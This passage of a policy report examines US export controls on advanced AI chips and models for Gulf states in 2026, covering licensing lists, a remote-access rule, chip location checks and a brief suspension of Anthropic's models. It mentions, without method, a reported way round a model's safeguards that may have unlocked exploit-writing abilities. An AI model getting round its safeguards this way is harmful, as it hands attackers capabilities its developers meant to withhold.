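| Other UAE companies, including state-owned ones and government contractors | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list |
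| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Yes |

If G42 and Core42 have not become US companies by their expiry date, they must apply again to stay on the list. US courts and regulators can reach an American company more easily, so BIS is trying to gain jurisdiction over the buyer itself. Expiry would stop new deliveries, but G42 would keep the chips it had already installed.

Exporters still have duties under the new rule. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises them to confirm that the recipient and every end user are on the list, and to continue their sanctions and end-use checks. But BIS no longer examines each sale in advance. Freifeld quotes a former Commerce Department official as saying there would no longer be room for debate inside the administration about companies like G42, whose licences had been contentious because the companies might serve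 Chinese customers.

Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that a member of the UAE's royal family who is behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. If she is right, the president had a personal interest in keeping the buyers happy, and so a reason not to enforce conditions against them. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026), Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, one of the main beneficiaries, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and defended the higher export status as good for security.

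Most of the promised chips had yet to arrive by late 2026. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in October that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, 4 per cent of the planned campus, should start operating during the year. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia's Humain will install about 27,000 chips in phases from the last quarter of 2026. A year earlier, Humain had announced plans to buy 600,000. Washington can therefore still withhold many chips from both countries, although it gave up some of that leverage over the UAE when it stopped requiring licences.

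### Chinese customers at a distance

A company in Shanghai can rent a chip in Abu Dhabi over the internet, so keeping the chip there does not prevent its use from China. Export law was slow to address this. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country requires a licence, but it did not stop those subsidiaries from renting chips owned by others.

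BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule on rented computing power, took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The operator also needs a licence if it later starts serving such customers. The rule therefore restricts how the chips are used long after delivery, and it binds a foreign company that may never have dealt with the US government.

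Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule sets a limit of 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power, at one data centre or a group of linked ones. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. An exception lets Chinese shopping and social media companies keep running recommendation systems abroad.

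The remote access rule applies to G42 and Core42 even though both are on the approved list. BIS stated in July that approval does not override its separate restrictions on end uses, and that these include the remote access rule. If Core42 rented 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company next year, it would need a licence for that customer, although it needed none for the chips.

Enforcing the rule depends on the operator knowing who its customers are. BIS requires operators to check direct and indirect ownership, but a Chinese company could rent through a firm in a third country whose owners are hard to trace. It could also spread its work over several unconnected data centres, each below the limit. It could still answer users' requests this way, but training one large model would be much harder, and BIS says it most wants to prevent training.

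BIS also plans to put pressure on governments that tolerate evasion, which may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export system. The UAE, which gained its higher status only in July, therefore has a reason to monitor G42's customers.

### Counting chips and locating them

According to the July rule, BIS keeps at least one export control officer in the UAE, who could inspect data centres there. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so 35,000 chips would fill about 490 racks, and a small team could count them and compare serial numbers within days. Large data centres are easier to inspect than the thousands of smaller shipments that pass through resellers and warehouses.

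Much of the known smuggling has gone through intermediaries like these. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case in which a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The same year, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that one US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The November 2026 rule singles out five countries for a high risk of diversion: Brazil and, in Southeast Asia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

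BIS has to enforce the November rule, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it (BIS, 2026). The July rule saves BIS an estimated 50 licence applications a year from the UAE, which is a small reduction in office work given that BIS also loses the chance to refuse each of those sales.

A chip could also report its own location. In the simplest design, a trusted server near the approved data centre sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that Nvidia built into it and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer returns within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server. If somebody had moved it to Shanghai, more than 6,000 kilometres away, the answer would take at least 60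 milliseconds. A smuggler could make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but could not make it seem nearer, because the signal cannot travel any faster.

The method fails if someone extracts the secret key. A chip on an air-gapped network cannot answer an outside server, so an air-gapped military data centre would need a trusted server on site, which a foreign army might not accept. A chip that never leaves Abu Dhabi would also pass every check even if a hidden Chinese customer were using it.

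Location checks on chips were still voluntary in late 2026. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing software to monitor chips, including their location, but customers could choose whether to install it, and a smuggler would not. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make location checks compulsory. Hancock reports that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Congress in November to pass it with other chip bills, and that supporters want the bills included in the annual defence act. The departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had given them a new argument. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to focus more on compliance and end-use checks as a result.

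### A rule on weights that never applied, and a letter that did

The US government has also tried to control exports of the models themselves. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced chips. The rule also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. If BIS had enforced the rule, a US company would have needed a licence or an exemption to place such a model in a Gulf data centre.

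In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the rule stayed in the regulations, which confused exporters. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, added to the confusion, although the auditor cannot force the Bureau of Industry and Security to enforce anything. A November 2026 rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights.

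Between those dates the Commerce Department briefly imposed a much stricter control. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person used Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the company's most capable models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

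| Date in 2026 | What the Commerce Department did |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Required a licence for any foreign person's access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Exempted named organisations, and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Withdrew the requirement for both models |

Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes press reports of a more serious concern, that the method gave access to unrestricted abilities to find unknown flaws and write programs to exploit them. The government did not publish its evidence, so it is hard to judge between the two accounts.

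The legal basis was new. According to Mayer Brown, BIS had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and industry relied on them. A bill in Congress to let BIS regulate remote access suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked the power. The letter also used a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to restrict foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

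Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for the technical evidence and asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). If they did, the order had taken those abilities from defenders without keeping them from attackers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that no such review was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

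Anthropic negotiated the return of its models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a 26 June letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports his announcement four days later that BIS had evaluated the remaining risk and withdrawn the controls. The department kept the option of reimposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

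The letter took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models itself and could switch them off. It would have had far less effect on a copy already on a foreign ministry's sealed servers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one. The letter also restricted who could use the models regardless of purpose, so a Canadian hospital lost access just as a Chinese spy would. This gave governments already worried about depending on American suppliers a strong reason to want their own copy.

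As of December 2026, the United States had no general licence requirement for model weights. A US vendor installing its model in the Gulf would have to check the recipient and the end use, and might receive a letter like Anthropic's. The chips would usually be more closely regulated than the model.

### What the host state may do at home

Suppose an analyst in an Emirati security agency wants to match the records of everyone in the country, as the American defence analyst wanted to match her two files of phone locations. Her agency is an approved recipient of chips, the chips are in Abu Dhabi, and no Chinese company uses them. A visiting US officer would find the right number of racks. The analyst could run a downloaded model with no use policy, and no published condition of the July rule would stop her.

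The danger is real, because researchers have documented the use of Pegasus spyware against individuals in the UAE. Yet the harms BIS lists in the November rule are weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-attacks, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation, all threats that foreign armies and intelligence services might pose to the United States. The confidential licences for Humain and others may contain more, but the terms US officials have described concern security and reporting.

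Export law can take human rights into account. BIS has long controlled certain police equipment on human rights grounds, under the heading of crime control, and it blacklisted NSO over the misuse of its spyware. The July rule, however, adds crime control to the categories of goods that approved UAE recipients may be able to receive without a licence, subject to other restrictions in the regulations.

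The same change loosened limits on weapons. It removed the UAE from a group of countries for which BIS restricted exports meant for missiles and long-range drones. The removal will "eliminate restrictions on support" for the UAE's drone programmes, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). So the US government made it easier for a foreign army to obtain chips for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and parts for the weapons, within a few months of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over those two uses.

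Some arguments favour leaving domestic use unrestricted. To restrict it, American officials would have to judge how another state polices its own population, which few governments would permit and which the United States would not accept in return. Washington also valued the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its investment. A buyer facing too many conditions might turn to Chinese chips, and the United States would then lose its influence over both surveillance and diversion.

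These arguments work better against a broad ban on abuse than against a narrow exclusion of particular agencies. The US government had bargaining power, since it obtained a promise of matching investment in American data centres and a deadline for G42 to become a US company. The July list already distinguishes government agencies from state-owned companies and contractors. BIS could also have left out the police and the intelligence services, much as OpenAI says it kept the Pentagon's intelligence agencies off its service. An inspector can find out which agency runs a server without knowing what the agency is looking for. Excluded agencies could still borrow computing time from another ministry, but they would have to hide it.

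The American companies on the list may still be able to restrict some uses. If an Emirati agency rents computing power from Microsoft in Abu Dhabi, Microsoft's terms apply and the company can cut off the service, as it did with Unit 8200. If the agency buys its own chips, which it can now do without a licence, only its own government's rules apply.
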